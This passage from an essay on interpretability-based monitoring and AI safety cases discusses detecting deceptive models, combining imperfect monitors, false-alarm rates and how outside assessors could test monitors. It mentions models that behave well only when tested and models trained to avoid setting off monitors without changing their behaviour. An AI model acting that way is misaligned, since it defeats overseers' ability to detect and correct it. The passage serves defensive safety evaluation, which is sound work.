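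Neel Nanda argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His main reason is that existing tools explain only part of what happens in a model, so researchers can't show that something is absent from the rest. He does not think behavioral tests are reliable enough either, and he concludes that developers should use interpretability as one layer of defense among several. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda names the Sonnet 4.5 work as one of the cases that influenced him. It fits his position well because the researchers found that an important test was misleading without needing a full account of the model.

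Adding a mediocre method to a safety evaluation can still help a lot. If behavioral tests miss 10% of flaws and an internal method misses 30%, the two together miss 3%, provided that their misses are independent. If the internal method misses every flaw that the behavioral tests miss, it catches no additional flaws. A method's added value therefore depends on how often it catches flaws that the other methods miss, which a developer can't work out from its overall success rate.

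By late 2026 Anthropic's team had moved closer to Nanda's view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has shifted from trying to explain models fully toward work that should help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year before the end of 2027, they are still some way short of reliably detecting most problems.

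The update also explains why the work is now more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, developers will have to rely more on internal monitors, even if those monitors have not improved.

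### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evidence from a model's internals can already defeat a safety case. If a developer argues that a model behaves well when nobody is testing it, one confirmed experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 is enough to undermine the argument. Supporting a safety case requires much more evidence. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the main risks of using interpretability for safety.

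A safety claim has to be narrow enough to test. "The model has no harmful goals" is too broad to test with any existing method. A developer could more plausibly argue that, in a particular deployment, its monitors will catch at least 90% of attempts to insert a security flaw into code before the code runs. By the earlier calculation, 30 attempts with no misses would just about support that figure at 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent and representative.

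An outside assessor should choose those attempts, because developers tend to test their tools on the cases they used to build them. The assessor should also vary how the misbehavior gets into the model and report the worst result as well as the average. The assessor should hide some of the cases in the raw logs, so that the test covers the choice of what to scan. If the developer updates the model, the assessor would have to repeat at least part of the test. The assessor would have to repeat much more of it if the training penalized the model for setting off the monitor, since the model could then have learned to avoid setting it off without changing its behavior.

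The rate of false alarms needs to be measured too. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of a million daily transcripts sends 10,000 to reviewers every day. If ten of the million contain real misbehavior and the monitor catches nine, reviewers must read more than 1,000 flagged transcripts for each real case. The monitor's low miss rate is then weak evidence of safety unless someone has also measured how often tired reviewers overlook the real cases it flags.

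To check the developer's interpretation, the assessor needs to be able to run the exact model, record its activations, try other layers and methods, and see the searches that found nothing. Developers would have to keep the model available after an incident, which did not happen for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. For a natural language autoencoder, the assessor should see all the descriptions for a passage, since a developer could otherwise select the few most reassuring sentences.

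Even with all this, nobody may be able to show that real flaws resemble planted ones. A careful safety case would then assume that the monitors miss some real flaws and rely on restricting what the model can do, for example by denying it internet access or requiring a person to approve its code. The developer could still count the monitors as extra protection, but the case for release should hold without them.
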